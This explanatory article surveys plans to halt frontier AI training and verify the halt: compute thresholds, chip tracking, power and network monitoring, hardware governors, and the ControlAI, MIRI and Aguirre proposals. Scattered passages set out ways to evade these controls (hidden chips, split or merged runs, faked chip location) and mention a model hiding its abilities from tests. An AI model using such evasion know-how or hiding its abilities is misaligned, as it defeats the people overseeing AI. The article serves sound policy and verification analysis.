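# Plans to halt frontier AI training while building the means to verify the halt

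## What a training halt is and how computing power makes it checkable

A training halt is a binding stop to the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models above some agreed size. Since 2023 several groups have published plans for one, including the campaign group ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. They worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they expect companies to build before anyone knows how to control it. A halt is stricter than a slowdown, which only lowers the rate of progress, or "pacing", a common term in the debates of 2026 for deliberately delaying the arrival of AI of a given capability.

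The plans have costs, which some of their supporters acknowledge. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. Any such treaty would need both the United States and China. Neither trusts the other, so much of the technical work behind these plans concerns how one party can verify what another is doing.

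### Training and inference

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights through many repeated steps. In each step, chips run the model on a batch of text, measure the error in its predictions, work backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust all the weights slightly. Inference runs the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, without changing the weights.

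Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a rule of thumb of six operations per weight for every word or word-piece in the training text. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, known as FLOPs. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip usually used as a yardstick, can perform about 10^15 of them a second at best. At 40% of that speed, a single H100 would need about 3,000 years to train this model. Meta used 16,384 of them at once. Chips that share a job have to exchange results after every batch, so they need very fast links and usually sit together in one place.

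Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copies remain. Barnett concludes that a government worried about dangerous models should prevent their training, because controlling their use later would mean watching very small groups of chips.

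Training and inference are harder to separate than they used to be. Erben and colleagues point to models that become more capable by computing for longer at inference, and to training that relies on text generated by other models. A limit on training therefore does not cover all AI progress.

### Counting operations

The size of a training run follows from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second × share of time in use × seconds

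The third term is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Erben and colleagues write that it is normally 20% to 60%, and that a leading run usually lasts two to four months.

Take a data centre with 10,000 H100s that trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40%:

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

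That is a little less than Llama 3.1 took to train. The same data centre would pass 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in under three days. It would need four years to match xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was the largest run that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, knew of in mid-2026.

The formula gives a verifier an upper limit from very little information. Inspectors can count the chips, the manufacturer publishes their peak speed, and the share of that speed in use cannot exceed one. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a cautious verifier would assume the faster format and full use. For the example data centre, that gives 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, five times the realistic figure. The length of the run is also uncertain. Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense,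 but a government secretly breaking a treaty might not care about the economics.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's computing power that year went to research and training and half to inference.

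### Why the plans start from chips

AI progress depends on computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, explains why verification should begin with compute. Frontier developers need it, large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and outsiders can measure their capacity. Chips, unlike ideas, can also be physically withheld. Very few firms make the hardware. According to the brief, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Three companies supply the special memory those chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits.

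Code and ideas are harder to check than computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that scientists are obeying limits on AI research, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, but acknowledges that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A fixed limit in FLOP, which is meant to limit ability, would therefore allow more capable models over time unless governments kept lowering it or restricted the research as well.

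### What a verifier has to establish

MIRI's draft divides verification into finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and monitoring what all of them do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the same division and examines where each task can fail.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding existing chips the weakest point. Of some 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced nearly 16 million to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as in the data centre in the example above. Those chips are probably scattered, but nobody can show that they are. Satellites help find only big sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its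 size. One with 1,000 can use the same rooftop chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because they all come from a handful of plants. Inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication through packaging to installation, and if that failed, governments could stop production. Either measure, if it worked, would also keep the stock of hidden chips from growing.

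Verifiers also need to know what known chips are doing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a firm that builds verification hardware, gives examples of claims a country might want to prove, such as that certain chips only run inference or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Five methods for checking such claims come up repeatedly.

Inspectors can do their work with existing technology. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how they could match chip identifiers to a declared inventory, read activity logs, add up a site's total computing power and check seals like those nuclear inspectors use to detect undeclared movement. With permanent access, they could also catch tampering as it happens. However, they can only inspect sites they know about.

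Power readings can help distinguish training from inference. In training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the site's electricity use rises and falls with this cycle. Inference has no regular cycle because it serves requests as they arrive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter outside the operator's control, taking two readings a second, could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs with 1% false alarms. Their data came from a simulation, though, and any other work with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists climate simulation and financial modelling among the heavy workloads that power readings alone cannot distinguish from AI training.

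Network limits are meant to block large training runs while allowing inference. Training chips must pass large volumes of data to one another, whereas inference sends out little more than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside, which is fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for groups to train a model together. The method requires physical access and only small changes to existing equipment, and the inspector never sees any code. Its weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train across slow connections.

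A verifier can audit declared work by re-running some of it. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and the verifier repeats a sample of the entries to see whether the results match. The aim is to show that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run, which is difficult. If the register accounts for 95% of the 21.6 million chip-hours in the data centre example, the missing 5% still amounts to about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than MIRI's draft would allow in a single run. The audit also has to take place on computers that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider very hard to arrange.

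On-chip mechanisms would build checks into the hardware. The time a chip takes to respond to servers in known locations could show roughly where it is. A secure processor beside the chip could record samples of its memory or control which other chips it can communicate with. These mechanisms work only if they resist tampering. For example, anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location.

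If none of this satisfies a rival, the chips can be switched off while inspectors watch. This is reliable, but it also prevents the owner from using the chips for any legitimate purpose.

### The problem of order

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to halt training unless it can see that the other has stopped. The methods available today for checking this are intrusive, and methods that would not expose secrets will take years to build. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic and considers rules for data centres verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort. The UN brief reports that expert opinion on hardware that could satisfy rival states ranges from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars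 to totally impossible.

Waiting for better verification tools makes their job harder, because improving algorithms let developers do the same training with fewer chips. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a run that once took 10,000 chips will take about 370 after three years, far too few for satellites to find. At the upper estimate of sixtyfold a year, it would take fewer than 170 after one year. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to say how long it is safe to wait.

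One response is to halt first. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, applies this idea to a slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors would enter each other's AI companies now, with access to work logs and code, and engineers would use the time gained to develop better verification tools. The commentary answers the objection that inspectors would carry off trade secrets by arguing that both states can already steal most of them.

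Others would build the means of verification first. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, supports some preparation now but wants any decision to slow down to be made separately, and not lightly. This approach requires the least from governments that doubt the danger, but it takes time, which Barnett thinks is running out.

The remaining option is to tighten limits and verification together, in stages. MIRI's draft includes a route that begins with transparency measures and ends in the full halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with rules inside the United States and then extend them abroad. Much of the disagreement is about whether physical access can substitute for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart think it often can, if governments grant that access. No government has yet been asked to grant access on this scale for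 AI.

### Three things that can restart

A halt can apply separately to chip production, the use of existing chips and frontier training (training meant to produce models more capable than the best that exist). Each can restart for a different reason, though plans often describe lifting a halt as a single event.

A government might close chip factories because nobody can yet track their output, and that reason disappears once a register of new chips works. It might also keep them closed to lengthen "breakout time", the time a party that abandons the agreement would need to build the forbidden system. Existing chips can be used again as soon as monitors can tell inference from training, so each improvement in verification directly allows more use.

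For frontier training, even perfect verification would show only whether a rival is training a stronger model, not whether that model is safe. According to the UN brief, current techniques for examining the inside of a model are inadequate for proving much about it to anyone else. MIRI's draft therefore makes the return of frontier training depend on progress in alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. That progress could take decades. A promise to halt "until verification is ready" might therefore mean a few years without certain chips or a very long time without stronger models, depending on which restart it refers to.

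Any plan of this kind has to answer the same questions:

1. What stops first?
2. What holds the stop in place before good verification tools exist?
3. What do the parties build while it lasts?
4. What must be true before chip factories reopen, before existing chips run again, and before frontier training resumes?

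## 2023 and 2024: compute caps and ControlAI's "A Narrow Path"

Public calls for a halt began in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter. *A+AI* (2024), a survey of AI threats and remedies, summarises the letter as proposing a six-month worldwide pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories appealed first to the companies and wanted governments to step in if they refused. They asked for a pause that outsiders could verify but didn't describe how to verify it. The limit would also have been hard to check, because nobody can measure how powerful a model is until it has been trained.

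The same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt in which governments would shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and track all GPUs sold. They would also cap the computing power of any training run, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and make no exception for their own armed forces. Shutting clusters down is crude but easy to verify. Tracking sales is weaker because it would show where new chips went but not where buyers had put the ones they already owned. For the remaining cases, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.

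### A cap with one exempt laboratory

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a numerical limit on training compute and an institution to carry out the halt. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who worked at ControlAI, wrote it for the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They argue that the risk of extinction comes chiefly from scaling, the building of ever larger and more autonomous models. Most useful AI, such as software that detects cancer, does not depend on scaling, so a limit on training compute would stop a few companies and affect almost no one else.

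Miotti and Wasil proposed two limits. Only a single international laboratory could train models above 10^24 FLOP, which they describe as around the size of ChatGPT. A company that wanted to train a model between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to convince a regulator that the risk was acceptably low. Miotti and Wasil's examples of suitable evidence include proof that the developer understands how the model reaches its conclusions, or that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative. They also admit that AI experts do not know how to supply such evidence. Until someone found out, a strict regulator would have to refuse every application, so the ban would in practice start at 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the stated cap.

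The exempt laboratory is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans at a wide range of intellectual tasks). It would employ scientists from all member countries in a closed facility with an isolated network, where they would study how to control very capable systems. It could build such systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely. MAGIC would also set and revise both limits and run the emergency shutdown system. It would therefore help decide when it was safe to proceed, despite having the strongest scientific interest in proceeding. Miotti and Wasil rely on oversight by the member governments to guard against this conflict of interest.

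Miotti and Wasil wanted binding law because they distrusted the companies' own alternative, "responsible scaling policies". Under such a policy, a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and adjust its plans according to the results. They object that each company chooses how much risk to accept, that nobody can enforce the promise, and that a company may drop it if a competitor looks more reckless. The tests would also need a complete list of dangerous abilities, which nobody has. Above all, they think a developer should have to show in advance that a model is safe, as the operator of a nuclear plant must, whereas these policies let training continue until someone shows that the model is dangerous.

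Their timetable starts with the United States or Britain, which would cap training compute by government order, then register all large training projects and set up a "kill switch". This would be a small team of officials with a direct line to AI developers and cloud companies, who could order them to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Miotti and Wasil suggest that the team hold regular drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The same country would then draft a treaty, present it six months after Bletchley and have most of the major AI powers sign within twelve. States that joined would gain access to MAGIC's expertise, while those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions.

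On verification, Miotti and Wasil noted that only a few data centres could support frontier training. They expected monitoring to borrow from nuclear arms control and, eventually, to use mechanisms in the hardware. The national cap could take effect before any of this was ready. They argued that governments unable to impose a cap at once should at least build the institutions and infrastructure for a later one. Preparation was a fallback in this 2023 plan, though some later plans made it the first step.

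### What the draft treaty would verify

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out the international stage in thirteen draft articles that draw on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each member state would ban the development, transfer, possession and use of civilian and military AI above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it.

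The means of checking compliance would come later. Members would report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips to international authorities. The reporting system would have to allow full verification of declared sites and detection of secret ones, but the text does not explain how a state's own report could reveal a site it is hiding. On inspections, members promise only to negotiate in good faith about a protocol for independent evaluators, and they make the same promise about the agency that is supposed to enforce the treaty. The cap could bind both the United States and China before any foreign inspector had the right to enter a data centre in either country. Until then, the halt would depend on national law, whistleblowers (whom each member would have to protect) and a hotline between leaders.

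Some of the treaty's drafting would cause problems in practice. It counts only 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a literal reading would leave most of their work uncounted. The ban on possession would also cover existing models. Llama 3.1, which Meta released for anyone to download in 2024, was trained with 38 times the compute the cap allows, and the treaty includes no procedure for finding or deleting copies. The draft also defines "algorithmic improvement", but no article restricts it.

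A member could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The treaty would leave existing chips in place for other work, so a withdrawing state would still have its data centres when the notice period ended and could exceed the cap within days. Other states would have to respond before then.

The cap could end only if the new agency lifted it after acquiring compelling evidence that the agency could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Better verification would make the cap easier to enforce but would not end it sooner.

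Evidence that would satisfy this condition may be very hard to produce. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), cites the British government's AI safety institute, which says current tests cannot certify a system as safe. The review contrasts Miotti and Wasil with Luca Righetti, a policy researcher who expects governments will need proof of danger before they interrupt development. Righetti would therefore design tests whose results could settle the matter, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. A model's ability to answer questions about biology does not show that it can do this. With tests as inconclusive as today's, training would probably continue under Righetti's rule, which requires proof of danger, and would probably stay banned under Miotti and Wasil's, which requires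 proof of safety.

### How low to set the limit

Proposals from the same period set very different compute limits. Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote "A Narrow Path", drafted a treaty with a joint laboratory for models above one limit and a complete ban above another. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international system for certifying how countries regulate AI, and the campaign group PauseAI published its own plan. The table gives the limits that Scholefield and colleagues collected. The last column shows how long a data centre with 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would take to reach each limit.

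| Training compute | What happens above it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Developer must show evidence of safety (Miotti and Wasil) | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Only a joint laboratory may train (Bilge) | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Only MAGIC may train (Miotti and Wasil); regulation begins (Trager and colleagues) | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | Regulation begins (PauseAI); duties for models with "systemic risk" (EU AI Act) | 29 days |
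| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Nobody may train (Bilge) | 72 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Developer must report to the US government (President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked) | 9.5 months |

A lower compute cap gives more protection if states obey it, but violations are harder to detect. A single H100 could reach 10^21 FLOP in a month, so inspectors could not realistically find every violation of the lowest limit. A hundred H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in nine and a half months. Exceeding a cap of 10^26 FLOP would take thousands of chips and be much easier to notice, but that cap would allow models far more capable than a cautious treaty would permit.

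A fixed cap also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil's treaty calls for a review at least once a year, but Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think reviews might be needed every couple of months. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap just before an annual review would achieve what had taken three times the cap a year earlier. If they became sixty times as efficient, the highest estimate, the run would match one of 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier, well above what Llama 3.1 took.

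Critics of compute limits add that the link between compute and ability is only an observed pattern and may not hold. Scholefield and colleagues review possible replacements, including a model's design, the quality of its training data and forecasts of its abilities. All are harder to measure than compute, so most proposals keep a compute limit as a first filter.

### Phase 0: national bans and licences

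No government had capped training compute by October 2024, when ControlAI published a much broader plan. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and colleagues, 2024) aims to describe a response to the risk of extinction that would work for at least 20 years and that countries would coordinate voluntarily. The plan has three phases, called Safety, Stability and Flourishing.

Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should introduce immediately. If governments carry them out properly, the authors expect that nobody will be able to develop superintelligence for 20 years. The figure describes how long the protection should last, and the summary of the plan does not promise that training will resume when the time is up. Phase 0 has four safety conditions:

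- No AI may improve other AIs.
- No AI may be capable of breaking out of its environment, the computers and networks in which its operators mean it to stay.
- No AI may be "unbounded". Developers must be able to predict what it can do and justify its safety before they deploy it.
- No AI may be generally intelligent enough to reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

Only the last of these can easily be turned into a limit on compute. The others concern what a system does or could do, and a small model can violate them too. A verifier who counts chips and reads power meters would learn little about whether an AI had helped to design its successor. Finding that out requires access to code, logs and staff, which a national regulator can demand from a company but a foreign government cannot.

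Licences put the limit on general intelligence into effect. The authors of *A Narrow Path* prefer to measure training compute over the number of weights in a model because regulators can monitor it more easily. The figures appear in a companion brief for governments, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which is undated. It describes three licences:

- A developer needs a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP.
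- A data centre or cloud company needs a compute licence if it operates more than 10^17 FLOP per second.
- A business that builds on a licensed model needs an application licence, which the regulator grants automatically unless the changes make the model significantly more capable.

The compute licence covers sites with as few as 50 to 100 H100s, depending on whether the regulator counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations, which the brief leaves open. A site with 100 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would need almost eight years to reach the 10^25 FLOP of the training licence. Someone who wanted to train such a model in 90 days at unlicensed sites would have to link more than 30 of them over ordinary connections, which is still difficult. The low limit gives a regulator time to notice a growing cluster well before it can do forbidden work, but it also requires the regulator to license a great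 many ordinary computing businesses.

Licensed data centres would track their hardware and identify their customers. In an emergency, a regulator could call on the cloud company or the developer to shut a model down. A commenter on ControlAI's announcement of the plan pointed out that those firms might hesitate because a shutdown would cost them money, and suggested letting the regulator shut models down directly. The commenter also noticed that the plan provides for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which build controls into the chips, and took the firms' duty to be a stopgap until such chips are common. On that reading, Phase 0 relies on legal duties until technology can replace them.

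The regulators would be able to stop a training run or close a whole project, permanently revoke licences, have teams dismissed and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

All of this can begin under national law. Phase 0 also includes a treaty on common limits, but a country could pass the licensing laws without waiting for other countries to sign or for an international inspectorate to exist. However, the laws would bind only companies within that country's reach, and they would give its government no new way to learn whether a rival had restrained its own companies.

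### From Phase 0 to controlled development

Phase 1, Stability, is meant to supply the international part. Its institutions should prevent rivalry between states, or secret development by a government or private group, from making the controls collapse. They include a joint research project called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, whose role is similar to MAGIC's in 2023. One reader of the plan compared the idea to a Manhattan Project for AI with a ban on competitors, and suggested that industry might accept it more readily if GUARD could sell shares and access to its models.

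In Phase 2, Flourishing, humanity would work on the scientific foundations for human-controlled "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. "A Narrow Path" calls for engineering methods that make AI safe by design and a science that can measure intelligence. At present, developers train a model first and find out afterwards what it can do. With such a science, they could predict a system's abilities and limits before building it, much as engineers calculate the load on a bridge.

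The summary of *A Narrow Path* describes only in general terms how the plan moves between phases. Phase 0 should start immediately, and Phase 2 should start once countries have prevented rogue superintelligence and have a stable international system in place. Neither phase has to wait for a particular verification technology, and the summary gives no test for whether the system is stable. Good verification would clearly help, but the plan includes it only as one part of stability and does not require anyone to certify that it is ready.

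The plan allows stronger AI again in Phase 2 on the basis of scientific progress, much as the 2023 treaty would allow it given compelling evidence of safety. Until then, companies may use existing chips for ordinary work, and a regulator may license the training of large models that meet the four conditions. Unlike some later plans, Phase 0 neither halts chip production nor consolidates chips, so the world's stock of AI chips would keep growing during the 20 years. A state that abandoned the agreement late in that period would have better algorithms and could draw on far more computing power than one that left at the start.

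### Objections to the four conditions

Readers criticised the plan as soon as it appeared, including several who shared its aims. One commenter thought that the ban on AIs improving AIs was too burdensome and would add little protection beyond the other three conditions. The commenter also thought that a government would either fail to pass the ban or weaken it until it was useless, and preferred a less burdensome plan that kept the other conditions and relied more on reacting to dangers as they appeared.

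ControlAI replied that the rule applies only to "found systems", meaning AI that someone has found through mathematical optimisation, as opposed to software that people have written. A program that an engineer writes to tidy up training data would be exempt, as would most other software. The commenter answered that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is a found system. This is correct, because training is a form of mathematical optimisation. A company that let a language model write part of its training code would therefore arguably break the rule. Whether the restriction is justified depends on how much of the danger comes from AI that speeds up its own development. ControlAI regards this as one of the main routes to superintelligence, and without the rule, any developer who stayed below the compute limits could still pursue it.

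Another commenter considered algorithmic progress the plan's main weakness, because monitoring large data centres does little to stop researchers from finding more efficient ways to train models. Lowering the licence threshold would compensate for a while, but more and smaller sites would then need supervision. MIRI's 2025 draft addresses the problem by restricting some of the research itself, whereas *A Narrow Path* restricts it only when an AI is making the improvements.

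### Would states join, and would China's regulators enforce it?

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, which runs short research contests on AI safety, invited participants to look for flaws in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces a summary of the entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who concluded that states need stronger incentives to sign the treaty. A contest reviewer agreed that Phase 0 gives states little reason to join. Giftson also found the rules on AI capabilities technically weak and the licensing system unfair, and proposed that oversight begin where chips are made. Even with these changes, he did not think anyone could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

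The complaint about incentives is serious. Miotti and Wasil had at least suggested some in 2023, including export controls on chips for states that stayed out and shared expertise for those that joined. Export controls work best against countries that cannot make their own chips, and they would have little effect on the United States, whose companies lead the field and whose agreement matters most.

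Another entrant in the contest, who had lived in China, considered how the plan would work there. *A Narrow Path* calls for regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". The entrant argued that a regulator in a one-party state faces pressure from the central government, local officials and favoured companies at once. The regulator might start with small concessions, such as leaving a training run out of a report or accepting a test in which a model has hidden its abilities, and end by overlooking work on superintelligence.

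Local government is another weak point. Provincial leaders gain from growth and prestige, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company from central government inspectors. The entrant compares this with China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, when officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect their factories. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. The plan relies on data centres and cloud companies to identify customers and shut models down, and these are spread across many such jurisdictions.

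Companies might also evade the rules without any official's help. A developer could use grey-market chips to train several models, each below the licence threshold, and later merge them into a more capable system. It could also keep training within the limit and give the finished model more computing time to answer. The entrant thought Chinese firms were more likely to try these methods because they face weaker legal liability and fierce competition, but companies in other countries could use them too.

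Finally, a government that accepts the treaty may change its mind. The entrant argued that China has more reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips, and less once it can make advanced chips at scale. The United States, already in the stronger position, could also decide that its lead is worth more than the agreement. *A Narrow Path* deals with defection by states in Phase 1, after the treaty is in place. The entrant wanted the rewards and penalties settled from the start, with a promise that members would share the profits of safe AGI.

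The entrant did not conclude that a treaty with China was hopeless, and suspected that the United States and its AI companies might be the larger obstacle. China's civil nuclear industry offered a model, because its regulators answer to ministries under Party leadership, yet inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work alongside them and the system has a good record. A revised plan could drop the requirement that regulators be independent, and ask instead that they be competent and that foreigners be able to check their work. Verification would then matter more. *A Narrow Path* needs little verification as long as each state trusts the other's regulator, but if the regulator is not independent, foreign access has to replace that trust. Bilge and Dave Kasten, who helped write *A Narrow Path*, commented on a draft of the entry, but ControlAI did not publish a separate response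 to the entry's argument.

### From a cap to a licence

In its brief for governments, ControlAI turns the plan into a request that a single parliament could act on. The plan would turn the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries set up after Bletchley to study advanced AI, into independent regulators with the power to enforce rules. A new AI Safety Board, advised by a scientific group, would define the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model. The American version adds product safety and threat assessment to the regulator's work. In the British version, ControlAI stresses that the country could still benefit from practical AI.

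Miotti and Wasil's 2023 cap would have forbidden all training above 10^24 FLOP outside MAGIC. The ControlAI brief is milder in one important respect, because it would let a company train above 10^25 FLOP if the regulator accepts its plan for reducing risks, including the conditions under which it would shut the system down. The brief would ban some kinds of AI outright, whatever their size: superintelligent or unbounded systems, systems that can escape their environment, and systems that improve other AIs. A developer who breaks these bans could lose its licences, have its models deleted and face criminal charges.

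Frontier training could therefore continue for some time under such a law, until the regulator judged that the next model might cross one of these lines. The regulator would have to judge this before training, when nobody can yet test the model. The brief mentions benchmarks of general intelligence alongside compute but does not give a score at which the regulator should refuse a licence. The law could halt frontier training entirely or allow every run that companies proposed, depending on how strict the regulator was.

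## Early 2025: plans to build the means of halting first

ControlAI's licensing laws would work through regulators and courts, so a country could pass them without modifying any chips. Several proposals from the first half of 2025 focused more on the equipment and institutions needed for a halt. Political support for an immediate halt was weak, and some of the authors hoped governments would agree to build the means to halt training before agreeing to halt it.

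### Aguirre's two limits

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should prevent both superintelligence and AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks systems lacking at least one of these properties could still provide most of the benefits people want from AI.

The essay's policy chapter, *How to not build AGI*, proposes two hard limits. To keep AI from becoming too capable, it would cap the total compute behind any AI output, including training, at 10^27 FLOP. It would also cap the speed of any system at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s, to keep AI from operating too quickly. Companies would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

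The training limit is a thousand times higher than Miotti and Wasil's 2023 cap, and Aguirre notes that no system trained by early 2025 had reached it. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to do so. The largest developers have since reached about that scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites New York Times figures of nearly 10^27 operations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

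Aguirre concedes that a limit this high probably would not prevent AGI powerful enough to do serious harm. The essay therefore relies on liability and licensing for systems below the limit. Developers of AGI would be liable for any harm it caused, whether or not they were at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Legislators could introduce such liability quickly, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force. Licensing would follow, requiring a national authority to approve a safety plan before anyone trained an AGI.

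### Counting the computation behind an answer

Under earlier compute caps, a developer could stay below the limit by dividing the work among several models. *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to the essay, is meant to prevent this by counting every computation whose result could have changed the model's output. The total includes preparing the data and fine-tuning the model. If another AI wrote some of the training text, the total also includes that AI's training, and the count continues back in this way until it reaches material that a human has significantly changed.

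Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses its answers to train a small one with another 10^24. The small model's total is at least 5.01 × 10^26 FLOP, although its own training used 1/500 as much compute as the large model's. The total for a system merged from several models would be the sum of their totals, which addresses one of the evasions that the contest entrant found in "A Narrow Path".

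Two of the exceptions look easy to exploit. If a company trains ten models and its staff discard nine, only the tenth counts, although the company may have learned much from the others. Aguirre also does not specify how much a person must change a text to restart the count, so a company might pay people to lightly edit machine-written training data.

For the second limit, Aguirre divides the compute used to produce each new output by the time since the previous one. Separate customers' conversations do not affect each other, so on a literal reading the limit applies to each conversation separately, and a company could serve millions of people without exceeding it. AI agents that exchange results would be counted together. Aguirre also offers a shortcut, which is to use the total speed of the cluster running the model. For a large shared data centre this would give a much higher figure, so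 a regulator would have to choose between the two methods.

### Chips that need permission

Aguirre wants the chips themselves to help enforce the limits. Phones already contain hardware that rejects unapproved software, and Apple can lock a stolen one remotely. An AI chip with similar features would hold a secret key for signing messages and would answer to a "governor", which could be the manufacturer, a government or several governments together. The governor would have three main controls:

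- **Location.** The governor times the chip's signed replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres.
- **Permitted connections.** Each chip has a list of the other chips it may communicate with, and its hardware blocks all others. If the chips in a group of 128 list only one another, they cannot become part of a larger cluster.
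- **Metered licences.** The governor permits a fixed amount of computation. When the chip has used it up, it stops until a new licence arrives.

With metered licences, the governor can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. How soon the chip stops depends on the size of the licence. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would take about a month to use up a licence for 10^21 FLOP. If 10,000 such chips had just renewed their licences when the governor decided to stop them, they could still perform 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling for a single run in MIRI's draft. One-day licences would limit them to about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

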